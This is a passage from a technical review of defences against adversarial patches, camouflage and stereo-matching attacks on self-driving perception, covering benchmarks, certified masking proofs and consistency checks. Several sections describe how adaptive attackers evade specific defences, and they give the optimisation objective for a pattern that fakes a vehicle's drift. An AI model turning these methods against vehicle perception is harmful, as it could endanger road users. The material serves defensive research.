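The first map may not measure what Jing and colleagues intend. Mutual information is zero between two neighbouring windows of plain blue sky, because neither contains any uncertainty for the other to remove. But it can be very high between two unrelated windows of fine random texture, because nearly every pair of pixel values in a small window occurs only once. PAD keeps the high values, so according to the published formulas, it marks busy texture whether or not it is related to its surroundings. Inverting the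 map would mark the sky instead.

The second map depends on how the patch got into the picture. A patch pasted in by software has its own compression history, but a camera records a printed patch and the coat behind it together, so the difference in quality may be weaker, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests with pasted patches on the detector YOLOv8, the compression map alone did about as well as both maps together, with an average precision (AP) of 86.3 against 87.5 for one printable pattern and 82.2 against 81.5 for a naturalistic one.

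Road signs are also a problem, because ordinary ones look like patches under PAD's first premise. A stop sign, for example, is a bounded printed area whose content cannot be predicted from the trees behind it.

### Nine defences against pasted patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences under the same conditions. The researchers made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted each patch into 1,000 pictures, for a total of 94,000 images. The detectors had to find people, and the attacker knew the detector's internals but had not adapted the patch to the defence. The table shows results against hiding attacks for the nine defences without a proof. The last column shows the lowest average precision (AP) for any combination of detector and attack.

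| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | not given |
| SAC | Trained segmentation | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| PAD | Mutual information, compression and segmentation | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained detection | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| NAPGuard | Trained detection | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | Sharp pixel changes | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 |
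| Zmask | Strong network activity | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.53 | 55.79 |

NutNet has the best average score, and its worst score is far better than any other defence's worst. LGS, a simple method from 2019, comes fairly close to the leaders. A defence can also lower a detector's score. YOLOv7 scored 65.14 under attack with no defence, but 63.66 with NutNet and 56.53 with DIFFender, probably because the masks hid parts of the picture that the detector needed.

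PAD took about 30 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 m in that time. SAC was the fastest defence, and NutNet was among the faster ones.

A more accurate mask did not always stop more attacks. Accuracy is usually measured by overlap, the area that the mask and the patch share divided by the total area they cover. NAPGuard had the highest overlap, but NutNet left fewer successful attacks. Against TC-EGA, an attack that uses clothing textures, NAPGuard had an overlap of 49% and restored the AP to 68.2, while NutNet had an overlap of 44% and restored it to 80.2.

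Two different mistakes can get the same overlap score. A mask that covers the whole patch plus three times as much background scores 25%, and so does a mask that covers only a quarter of the patch. The first mask removes the attack completely, but the second may leave it working. PAD tends to make the first mistake. This can be harmless when the patch is on someone's chest, because the head and legs remain visible. On a stop sign, a mask four times the size of the patch might hide the whole sign. The defences also found large patches more easily than small ones, but they restored detection less well when the patch was large, presumably because a large mask leaves less of the person to detect.

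### Printed patches

The benchmark also includes phone photographs of 30 printed patches, taken from 3, 6 and 9 m at various angles and light levels. Defences that had done well with pasted patches generally did well here, but many of them now outperformed PAD, which often mistook people for patches. This fits the weakness in PAD's compression map. The distances are short for driving, since a car at 50 km/h needs almost 10 m to stop under full braking.

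Two earlier tests used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that are not there. The patches rarely worked even without a defence, which left little room to measure a defence's effect. Liu and colleagues trained SAC on most of APRICOT's patches and tested it on the remaining six, which appear in 138 photographs. SAC cut the attack's success rate from 7.97% (11 photographs) to 2.17% (3 photographs). Jing and colleagues report 2.27% for PAD (3 of 132), so different results on two or three photographs could change the ranking.

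All the benchmark's pictures are of people, and there is little evidence from settings closer to traffic. On xView, a collection of overhead images, Liu and colleagues found that SAC raised the AP from 7.1 to 23.0 under an adaptive attack with patches 75 pixels wide, compared with 27.2 on clean images. This suggests that SAC can work on things other than people, but results from overhead images are weak evidence of how it would perform on roadside signs.

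### When the attacker knows what the software is looking for

SAC performed well against the adaptive attack in its own paper. On everyday objects, the detector's AP with SAC was 45.0 when the attacker ignored the defence and 44.0 when the attacker accounted for it, compared with 14.4 with no defence. But in the benchmark, adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC.

The two results may differ because SAC's robustness came mostly from its training. Under adaptive attack, the segmenter alone restored the AP to only 18.7. Training against patterns aimed at the segmenter raised it to 40.5, and filling in the squares added the rest. Those training patterns were all squares of pixel noise that the software adjusted step by step. Jing and colleagues tested SAC on six naturalistic patches, and for five of them it located fewer than 2% of the copies. To evade it, an attacker who knows about SAC could therefore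 start with a pattern that looks like a picture, without solving a harder optimisation problem.

Adaptive attacks hardly affected PAD. The benchmark attributes this partly to PAD's use of semantic differences and partly to Segment Anything, which is so complex that an attacker has trouble computing a useful gradient. PAD's cut-off, removal of specks and choice of outlines also block the gradient. But the gradient explanation is weak, because an attacker could work around a blocked gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defences, or could blend the edges of the patch into the colours of the coat.

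PAD's slowness may also have protected it from attack. At 30 seconds per image, a search with 10,000 steps and one image per step would take three and a half days. Researchers comparing 11 defences might not run a search that long, though a determined attacker could. Making PAD fast enough for a car would also make it faster to attack.

DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet because its diffusion model adds randomness. This advantage may shrink if attackers average over more random draws. Jedi and Zmask have a sounder basis for their resistance. They look for high entropy and strong network activity, which the attack seems to need, so a patch that suppresses either becomes less harmful. LGS lacks this protection because it looks for sharp pixel changes, which only some patches have, and an attacker can require the pattern to be smooth. But Jedi and Zmask gave some of the weakest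 protection in the standard test, where the attacker doesn't know about the defence, restoring the AP only to 59 and 57.

### Patches that look like pictures

Naturalistic patches are the closest match to camouflage in this research. The table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people under two ordinary patch attacks, T-SEA and AdvPatch, and two naturalistic ones, GNAP and DM-NAP.

| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
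|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

SAC did not raise the score against the naturalistic patches, and the other defences raised it by only 3 to 13 points, partly because these patches did much less damage and left less to recover. Even so, PAD closed 58% of the gap between the undefended score and 100 for T-SEA but only 36% for GNAP. SAC closed 19% of the gap for T-SEA and none of it for GNAP.

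Disguise probably weakens an attack somewhat, because a pattern that has to look like a dog leaves the designer fewer choices. Despite the small amount of damage here, a naturalistic patch can be both harmful and hard to remove, depending on the detector. In tests by Jing and colleagues, six patches made by the GNAP method cut the AP of the detector YOLOv5s from 95.7 to between 30 and 38. SAC recovered less than five points for five of the six, while PAD restored the AP to between 42 and 79.

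Researchers had often explained why defences miss naturalistic patches by pointing to fine detail. Ordinary patches contain more sharp, rapidly changing detail than scenery does, and naturalistic ones supposedly do not. The benchmark tests showed little difference in fine detail between the two types. A second comparison used Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of pictures are in a trained network's internal description. The ordinary patches were close to one another, and the naturalistic ones were further away. A defence may therefore miss naturalistic patches because they differ from the patches it has learned to recognise.

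Retraining partly supports that explanation. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on the varied collection of patches raised their AP by 15.09 points on average, or by 12.5 points without SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak. NAPGuard improved from 71.4 to 85.7 against DM-NAP, and SAC from 70.0 to 76.9 against GNAP. However, the training set included both DM-NAP and GNAP, and the two types it left out, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, are not naturalistic. Whether a retrained defence would find a new kind of naturalistic patch therefore remains untested.

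A better patch finder may also mask more harmless pictures. Naturalistic patches are designed to look like ordinary pictures, so a delivery van with a cartoon dog on its side looks much like a van with such a patch. Masking the dog probably wouldn't stop a detector from finding the van, but masking the deer on an animal warning sign would remove the warning.

### Covering half the image at a time

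A certified defence can mask a patch without recognising it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each line, it blanks out each side of the image in turn, making 120 masked copies in total. It then runs an ordinary detector on every copy and on the full image.

If the patch lies entirely on one side of a line, at least one copy contains none of it, so nothing the attacker prints on the patch can change the detector's output for that copy. The detector finds the object if enough of it is still visible in that copy.

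The attacker might still get that correct box thrown away. The same object appears in many copies, so ObjectSeeker removes duplicates. It drops a box $b_m$ from a masked copy if some box $b$ from the full image, which the attacker may control, covers more than a fraction $\tau$ of it (0.6 in the main tests). But then $b$ shares more than $\tau|b_m|$ pixels with $b_m$, and at most $|b_m \setminus b_{gt}|$ of those can lie outside the real object $b_{gt}$. So $b$ must cover more than this share of the object:

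$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

If a masked copy shows half the object and the detector draws a box exactly around that half, the bound is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Either the correct box is kept, or the box that replaces it covers at least 30% of the object. Later merging only makes boxes larger. An object counts as certified if the bound is positive for every possible patch position.

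In the main tests of this guarantee, a final box only had to have the right label and touch some part of the object to count as a success, even if it covered the whole image. A car could learn from such a box that a stop sign was somewhere ahead, but it couldn't use the box's height to work out the sign's distance.

Xiang and colleagues tested a square patch that covered 1% of the image. Using a detector based on the Swin Transformer, they certified 68.0% of objects in VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, when the patch was far from the object, 55.2% when it was close and 22.5% when it could be on the object. On COCO, a harder collection, the figures were 34.9%, 24.8% and 11.7%. A disguised sign or vehicle carries its pattern on the object, so the lowest figure for each collection is the relevant one. The defense lowered AP on clean images by only about one point.

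Small objects are especially difficult to protect. In the default CARLA camera's image, a stop sign 38 m away is about 8 pixels across, while ObjectSeeker's lines would be 26 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically. Each mask covers everything on one side of a line, so it can remove the patch and leave part of the sign visible only if the line crosses the sign. In about four out of ten positions, no line crosses the sign, and the proof fails for any patch on it. More pixels alone wouldn't help, because the lines would spread out with the image. The car would need a narrower field of view or more lines, and each extra line means two more runs of the detector.

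Even with 30 lines, the detector runs 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues cut the time this takes to 40 milliseconds on the VOC images by using eight graphics processors and some shortcuts. That is fast enough for a car, but the method needs a lot of hardware.

The main version also assumes a single patch. In a small test on 200 images, with two patches of 0.5% each, the researchers certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could be on the object. The black-and-white stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign break this assumption. The defence could treat all the stickers as one large patch, but a mask that covered them all would leave little of the sign visible.

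When Jing and colleagues put a patch on nearly every pedestrian, ObjectSeeker sometimes did worse than no defence, in one case lowering YOLOv3's AP from 64.9 to 29.3. ObjectSeeker keeps all the boxes from the full image and adds others, so false or duplicate boxes probably caused the loss. With one T-SEA patch per image in the benchmark, as its proof requires, ObjectSeeker raised the AP from 32.2 to 69.2, while PAD and NutNet both reached about 87. But T-SEA is one fixed attack, and ObjectSeeker's certificate covers every attack within its limits, so these scores don't show which defence would do better against the worst attack.

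### An alert instead of a box

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, use a different proof. A second network examines the image through small overlapping windows and marks places that seem to contain an object. If the windows are $r$ pixels wide and $s$ pixels apart, a patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

of them in each direction. With a patch of 32 pixels, windows of 17 and a spacing of 8, that is six. The software can then limit how much those six influence the result. If the second network marks an object where the main detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an alert.

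DetectorGuard guarantees that a certified object will either be detected or trigger an alert. It lowered performance on clean images by less than 1%, including on images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. But when Xiang and colleagues paired it with the detector YOLOR, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 2.4% of clean COCO images and 5.2% of clean VOC images. At 20 images a second, even the lower rate would produce about 1,700 false alerts an hour.

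DetectorGuard does not guarantee that a detected object gets the right label, so an attacker could still make a stop sign pass as a speed limit sign. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car that mistakes another car for a pedestrian will stop anyway. For traffic signs, where the label matters, they suggest passing the detected box to a separate classifier that resists patches.

### Reading a sign under two masks

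Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, built such a classifier. It moves a square mask over the picture in steps, and the mask must be large enough that no patch can slip between two positions. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions in each direction, the step $s$ and mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

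Consider a picture 224 pixels wide with a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers about 2% of the picture's area. Trying six mask positions in each direction, 36 in total, requires a mask 64 pixels wide that moves 33 pixels at a time.

The classifier labels the picture with each mask applied separately. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser accepts that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that led to a minority label and adds a second mask in each position in turn. If all the resulting labels match that minority label, PatchCleanser accepts it. If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser accepts the majority label.

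The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the first masks covers it and gives the right label, so if all the first-round labels agree, they are right. A wrong minority label fails the second round, where all the labels must agree, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label. A right minority label passes under the first mask that covers the patch, because the patch stays hidden wherever the second mask goes. The software therefore falls back on the majority label only when that label is right.

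On ImageNet, a collection of pictures of 1,000 types of object, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, and Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Certifying a picture requires its true label, which a car doesn't have for the sign in front of it, so the car can't check whether its picture of the sign can be certified. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to pictures that contain several objects.

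Speed limit signs are difficult to classify when partly masked. If the sign fills the picture, a mask 64 pixels wide covers 29% of its width, which may hide the first digit. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 would then look the same, and no classifier could label all three correctly. A stop sign is easier because its colour, shape and lettering all identify it.

The size limit is strict too. On a stop sign 75 cm wide, a 2% patch is a square about 11 cm across. To cover a square patch of 30%, the masks would have to be 139 pixels wide, and two of them in opposite corners would hide 71% of the picture. If engineers underestimate the patch size, the masks may not cover the patch and the proof doesn't apply.

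### A car wrapped all over

The vinyl-covered Toyota breaks the assumptions of nearly all these defences. There is no small area to remove, because the pattern covers the object that the detector should find. SAC would look for a square, which doesn't match the car's shape. If PAD worked as intended, it would black out the whole car in the image. A detector might still recognise the silhouette, but it would lose the wheels and windows that could have helped.

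The proofs don't apply when the disguise covers the whole object. Xiang and colleagues assume that the patch never does, because otherwise not even a person could detect the object. That is true in their model, where the attacker can give every patch pixel any value and could make a car look exactly like empty road. A vinyl wrap can't do that, because it has to follow the car's body and keeps the car's outline and shadow, and people could still see the Toyota easily. The proofs therefore don't cover the wrap, even though it gives the attacker much less control over the image than the model allows.

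The mask could still be useful if the car didn't treat it as empty space. Liu and colleagues note that SAC's mask can serve as an attack alert. A car could also slow down for any masked area in its lane that is as wide as a vehicle, without deciding what the area contains. This would work only if the software masked the wrap, and ordinary vans with large adverts would also trigger the slowdown.

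## Cross-checking the camera over time, across views and against other sensors

A consistency check compares two descriptions of the same object and flags disagreement between them. It therefore requires no information about the attack pattern, unlike masking, which requires the software to find the pattern or guess its size.

Cross-checking assumes that a real object looks consistent from one image to the next, across cameras, to networks trained for different tasks, and to different kinds of sensor. It also assumes that an attack breaks at least one of these consistencies. The first assumption can fail because ordinary scenes also produce disagreements, which cause false alarms. The second can fail if an attacker finds a pattern that leads to the same wrong answer in both of the outputs being compared, which is easiest when both come from the same pixels. Even a correct alarm shows only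 that something is wrong, so the software must still determine which output to use.

### A person who moves like a car

People and cars move differently. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, used this difference to build PercepGuard, which checks the labels that an object detector assigns. Suppose a pattern on the back of a car makes the detector label it a person. The tracker still produces a sequence of boxes around the car, each described by its height, width and centre coordinates. PercepGuard feeds only these numbers, without the image, to a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary with each new box and classifies the object. If the network's result is "car" and the detector's label is "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm.

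On BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos, the network needed four or five boxes to reach its full accuracy of 95%. Man and colleagues estimate that a camera recording 30 images a second would collect five boxes in 0.17 seconds. But their videos had only five images a second, so five boxes spanned about 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 m. Five boxes recorded within 0.17 seconds would show much less movement and might not be enough. An accuracy of 95% also means a false alarm for one ordinary object in 20, which is far too many for a car to brake each time.

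The researchers attacked PercepGuard with digital patches that made a detector label cars as people. When the attacker did not try to evade PercepGuard, it caught at least 99.6% of the mislabelled cars. An adaptive attacker also made the detector's bounding boxes tall and narrow, like those around a person. With the largest patches, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the videos, the adaptive attack cut the detection rate to 85.7%.

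Man and colleagues then added the car's velocity and the object's velocity relative to the car to the network's inputs. An object that keeps pace with a car at 50 km/h can't be a person, even if its bounding box is as narrow as a person's. The table shows the results against adaptive attackers in drives simulated in CARLA, including attackers who could also falsify other sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Mislabelled cars detected | Attacks that succeeded undetected |
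|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| All three | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The car's own speed mattered most, and a printed pattern can't change it. Falsifying the speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the car. But the 85.7% came from real videos and the 99.4% from simulation, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement. These facts would also help less in a traffic jam, where a person can easily keep up with the cars.

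In real-world trials, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, but these used a screen or a projector instead of print. It also addresses only misreading, since an attack that hides an object may leave no boxes to check. A stop sign relabelled as a speed limit sign is hard to catch too, because both signs stand still by the road and their boxes have about the same shape. For signs, Man and colleagues point to earlier work by Gürel and colleagues, which checks fixed attributes such as colour, text and shape. A stop sign must be octagonal, for instance, and stickers don't change the outline of the metal. But if neural networks extract these attributes from the camera image, a pattern might fool them too.

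### When one print satisfies every check

Other researchers have found PercepGuard less reliable than Man and colleagues did. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested it on 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of 0.781. The rates that Man and colleagues reported would give an F1 score of about 0.97 if attacked and clean sequences were equally common.

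Two later checks use more evidence. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) check an object's parts, for example whether something tracked as a person has limbs that move like a person's. They found that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues combine cues including an object's shape, texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects.

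A pattern with enough printed area can pass several of these checks at once. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella print that shrinks a camera drone's tracking box, so the drone flies closer to the person it is following. The researchers used recorded drone video to test versions designed to evade particular checks. PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the ordinary attack but only 2.8% against the adapted one. For VOGUES, which the researchers had to partly rebuild, the rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%. A plain umbrella also set off VOGUES in 66.3% of cases, so adjusting it to ignore plain umbrellas would probably make it miss the attack too.

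The adaptation reduced the attack's success rate by no more than about ten percentage points. To get past VOGUES, the researchers designed the print to fool the tracker, an object detector and the network that estimates human poses at the same time. This was possible because all three networks used the same camera image.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

Checks over time are best at catching sudden changes, such as a box that jumps or a label that flickers. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern that produces a smooth change instead. As a self-driving car approaches a patterned vehicle, its viewing angle changes gradually. Most attackers try to make a pattern work equally well from every angle, but Ju and colleagues made the error grow with the angle, so that a vehicle that is parked or keeping to its lane seems to drift into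 the car's path.

For each of three consecutive sets of images, they measured how far the pattern shifts the vehicle's estimated position:

$$d_k = (\hat{c}_k - c_k)\cdot u$$

where $c_k$ is the centre of the vehicle's box without the pattern, $\hat{c}_k$ the centre with it, and $u$ the direction of the false movement. They then searched for the pattern that maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{2}(d_{k+1}-d_k-s)^2$$

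The first sum rewards a large shift. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises uneven movement, because it is zero only when the shift grows by the same step $s$ each time. Another term keeps the box's size, heading and confidence close to their normal values.

The researchers rendered the pattern on vehicles in nuScenes recordings. In the strongest case with unfamiliar scenes, meaning those not used to design the pattern, an SUV seemed to shift by 18 cm, then 37 cm, then 70 cm. Software that predicts the vehicle's movement and plans a response reacted to these shifts with hard braking (at least 3 m/s²) in 48% to 67% of unfamiliar scenes. The highest rate was 87.5% (seven of eight scenes), for a van in the same scenes used to design the pattern.

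These rates may partly reflect a planner that brakes easily. When the researchers removed the term that rewards movement, the final shift in their main test was only 12 cm, but the software still braked hard in 16% to 23% of scenes, compared with 58% to 65% for the full method. The test also used recordings, so it was not closed-loop.

The attack is difficult for PercepGuard to catch, because the detector correctly labels the vehicle a car and the false movement is one that cars often make. Ju and colleagues tested no defences, but *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a test of PercepGuard against a related attack, which slightly shifted the boxes that software draws from lidar data. PercepGuard flagged only four of 400 attacked scenes.

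A stricter check might compare a vehicle's movement with its heading. A parked car can't slide sideways, so if the software knew the car had been parked, a sideways drift with no change in heading would be suspicious. But a car changing lanes at 50 km/h and drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s turns by only about two degrees, which a camera could easily miss. Lidar would be a better check because it measures the vehicle's position directly, so a 70 cm error should stand out.

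For now, the attacker's main obstacle is that a pattern designed for one detection model works poorly on others. When the researchers tried a pattern designed for one of the three models on another, it shifted the vehicle by at most 13 cm in the last set of images.

### Two networks, one picture

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare two networks that process the same image. One is an object detector, and the other performs instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. A box and an outlined object match if they have the same label and overlap sufficiently, for example by at least 50%. If $M$ is the number of matches, $N_{det}$ the number of objects from the detector and $N_{seg}$ the number from the segmentation network, the consistency score simplifies to

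$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and the software raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

The researchers, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 BDD100K images. They attacked one network at a time with noise across the whole image, changing each pixel by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They measured the check by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. All 30 pairs scored above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

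Surprisingly, the most similar pairs of networks gave the most reliable alarms. Noise designed to fool one version of Faster R-CNN cut its average precision (AP) from 30.2 to 0.18. It also cut the AP of a segmentation network built on the same internal layers from 19.8 to 1.5. The two networks reported different false objects, so their scores disagreed. That disagreement is a very reliable alarm, but with both networks fooled, the car has no usable description of the road. With less similar networks, the second may still work after the first fails, but the alarm is less reliable.

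The next table shows the AP and average consistency score for one pair of networks under stronger attacks. The joint attack targets both networks, and the adaptive attack also tries to make their outputs agree.

| Attack | Detector AP | Segmentation AP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
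| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The check's AUC was 0.95 even when the adaptive attack gave agreement the most weight. But an AUC doesn't measure how many attacks the check would catch at a false alarm rate that drivers could tolerate.

These attacks all targeted the whole image, whereas a disguised sign affects one object. Suppose both networks normally find the same ten objects, and a pattern hides a stop sign from the detector. The networks then find 19 objects between them, 18 of which form matching pairs, so the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. The check would therefore miss the attack on a busy street, but would catch it on an empty road, where the sign is the only object and the score drops to 0. Checking each object separately would be more sensitive, but would also flag every small disagreement between the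 networks. If the pattern hid the sign from both networks, the score would stay at 1.

The team also tested a printed stop sign with a ShapeShifter pattern by driving a test vehicle towards it from 50 m away. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 and 20 m, but the segmentation network still found the sign, and the check logged an alert without passing it to the driving software. The test is useful because it used a real print and camera, although the pattern targeted only the detector. A car at 50 km/h could stop within 20 m, but one at 85 km/h could not.

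### Three cameras at two moments

An end-to-end driving model may not produce boxes or labels to compare, so Sahu and colleagues built their detector, AD², to work directly on the camera images, without access to the driving model's internals. Their CARLA tests simulated three attacks on the end-to-end drivers Transfuser and Interfuser: electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to the images, sound waves that blur them, and faint digital noise that creates ghost objects. None of these attacks involved a disguised object in the scene.

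Blur impaired driving the most. When it affected every image, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's fell from 74.24 to 1.47. Interfuser also strayed an average of 5 m from the centre of its lane. When blur affected only every eleventh image, or about two images a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser scored 70. Like the interference scores, these probably come from single drives.

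AD² takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small image network reduces each image to 64 numbers. Two transformers then process these numbers, one relating the three cameras and the other relating the two moments. A transformer is a type of network that learns which parts of its input to compare. A final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

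Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another, all of which it labelled correctly. They report a detection time of 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics processor. That is probably an average over many samples processed together, because it is so short. A car that checks each set of images as it arrives might wait longer.

To get its perfect score, AD² had to recognise what blur, strips and noise look like in the present images, so the score does not show that it detects inconsistency. In some cases, both moments were under attack, and the right label was "attack" even though the moments resembled each other. In others, only the earlier moment was under attack, and the right label was "normal" despite a clear change. CyberDet, an earlier detector that Sahu and colleagues used for comparison, reached 98.1% without AD²'s two comparison stages.

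AD² therefore depends on being trained on examples of the attack, and Sahu and colleagues tested it only on the three attacks used in training. They also tried a method that flags unusual images without being trained on attacks. It partly separated the blurred images from clean ones but failed to separate the other two kinds. A printed pattern would be even harder to detect by comparing images across cameras and over time, because it appears in every view. A car could respond to an alarm by switching to a simple backup controller and stopping safely, but the researchers left this for later work.

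### Stripes and the distance between two cameras

Two cameras side by side can measure distance as well as check each other. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference is larger for near objects. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, have a focal length of $f$ pixels, and show the object $u$ pixels apart, its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{u}$$

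This seems to defeat patterns that fool depth estimates from a single image, because the calculation uses geometry instead of learned cues. But the software first has to find the same point in both images. On a striped surface, one stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

$$K(x,u) \approx K(x,u+ns)$$

where $K$ measures how badly the images match at position $x$, $s$ is the spacing of the stripes in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number. Each value of $n$ gives an almost equally good match at a different distance.

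For a flat surface facing the cameras, with stripes repeating every $P$ centimetres, the false distance $Z'$ follows from the first formula:

$$\frac{Z'}{Z} = \frac{B}{B+nP}$$

If the cameras are 12 cm apart and the stripes repeat every 6 cm, matching each stripe to its neighbour makes a vehicle 10 m away seem either 20 m or 6.7 m away, depending on which neighbour is matched. The ratio of apparent to true distance is the same at any range, so the error can persist throughout the approach.

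*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker can control which false match the software makes by exploiting how the cameras sample pixels and how engineers calibrate them. Simple repeating patterns worked on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and two commercial stereo cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, obstacles seemed up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. Simulations in CARLA extended the result to speeds up to 40 km/h.

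In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The attack therefore used light, although someone could print a similar pattern. Ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error, according to the announcement, so a defence against it would be useful even if nobody attacked the car.

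A simple repeating pattern doesn't always fool a stereo camera. In a test in *DepthVanish*, a patch with such a pattern 7 m away produced an estimate of 7.1 m, and the researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure to cause larger errors. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage that accounts for both cameras' views. One version makes the target appear to be at the same depth as the background. A second camera therefore makes an attack harder, but a single print can still fool the pair.

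Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores from the matching process. When several matches score almost equally well, the software can suppress the doubtful distance. The team made a corresponding change to neural networks. Their approach addresses the cause of the error, which retraining does not. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), retraining protected stereo networks well against known patterns but poorly against new ones.

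Rejecting a doubtful match leaves the striped area without a distance. That may not matter if the stripes cover a small part of a vehicle, since the self-driving car can use the distance to the bumper and wheels instead. If the stripes cover the whole back, the self-driving car needs another source of distance. A pattern that creates one strong false match, rather than several equal ones, might pass the check.

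### What lidar and radar can confirm

A printed pattern alone has little effect on lidar and radar. Lidar measures positions more precisely than radar, but radar measures speed directly and works better in fog and rain. How much these sensors can help depends on what the pattern does.

| Effect of the pattern | What lidar or radar can add |
|---|---|
| Hides a vehicle or pedestrian | Something solid is in the lane |
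| Makes a vehicle seem nearer, further away or off to one side | A separate measurement of its position |
| Makes a shirt or advert look like a stop sign | Whether a separate sign plate is there |
| Hides a stop sign | A plate stands beside the road |
| Changes the apparent number on a speed limit sign | Nothing about the number |

Lidar could detect a stop sign's octagonal shape only at close range. At 38 m, a sign 75 cm across spans 1.1 degrees, so a lidar with 0.2 degrees between its rows of laser pulses would hit it with five or six rows, probably too few to tell an octagon from a circle. Even a clear octagon wouldn't show which road the sign applies to.

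Software can combine the sensors early, by feeding their data into one model, or late, by comparing the objects detected separately from each sensor's data. With late fusion, the rule for handling disagreements matters as much as the sensors. Suppose a pattern makes the camera software miss a vehicle 90% of the time, while the lidar software misses it 1% of the time. If their errors are independent and the car accepts a detection from either source, it misses the vehicle 0.9% of the time. If the car requires both to agree, it misses the vehicle 90.1% of the time. But a car that accepts either source also reacts to false detections from both, so an attack that makes the camera software detect a nonexistent object can still make the car brake.

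Early fusion may provide no independent check. Transfuser and Interfuser both use lidar, yet their scores collapsed in tests by Sahu and colleagues that changed only the camera images. A model trained to drive with both sensors may learn to rely heavily on the camera, and nothing in the training forces it to favor the lidar when the two conflict. In the stereo study, SGM-DDC was still vulnerable to repeating patterns even though it combines stereo images with lidar.

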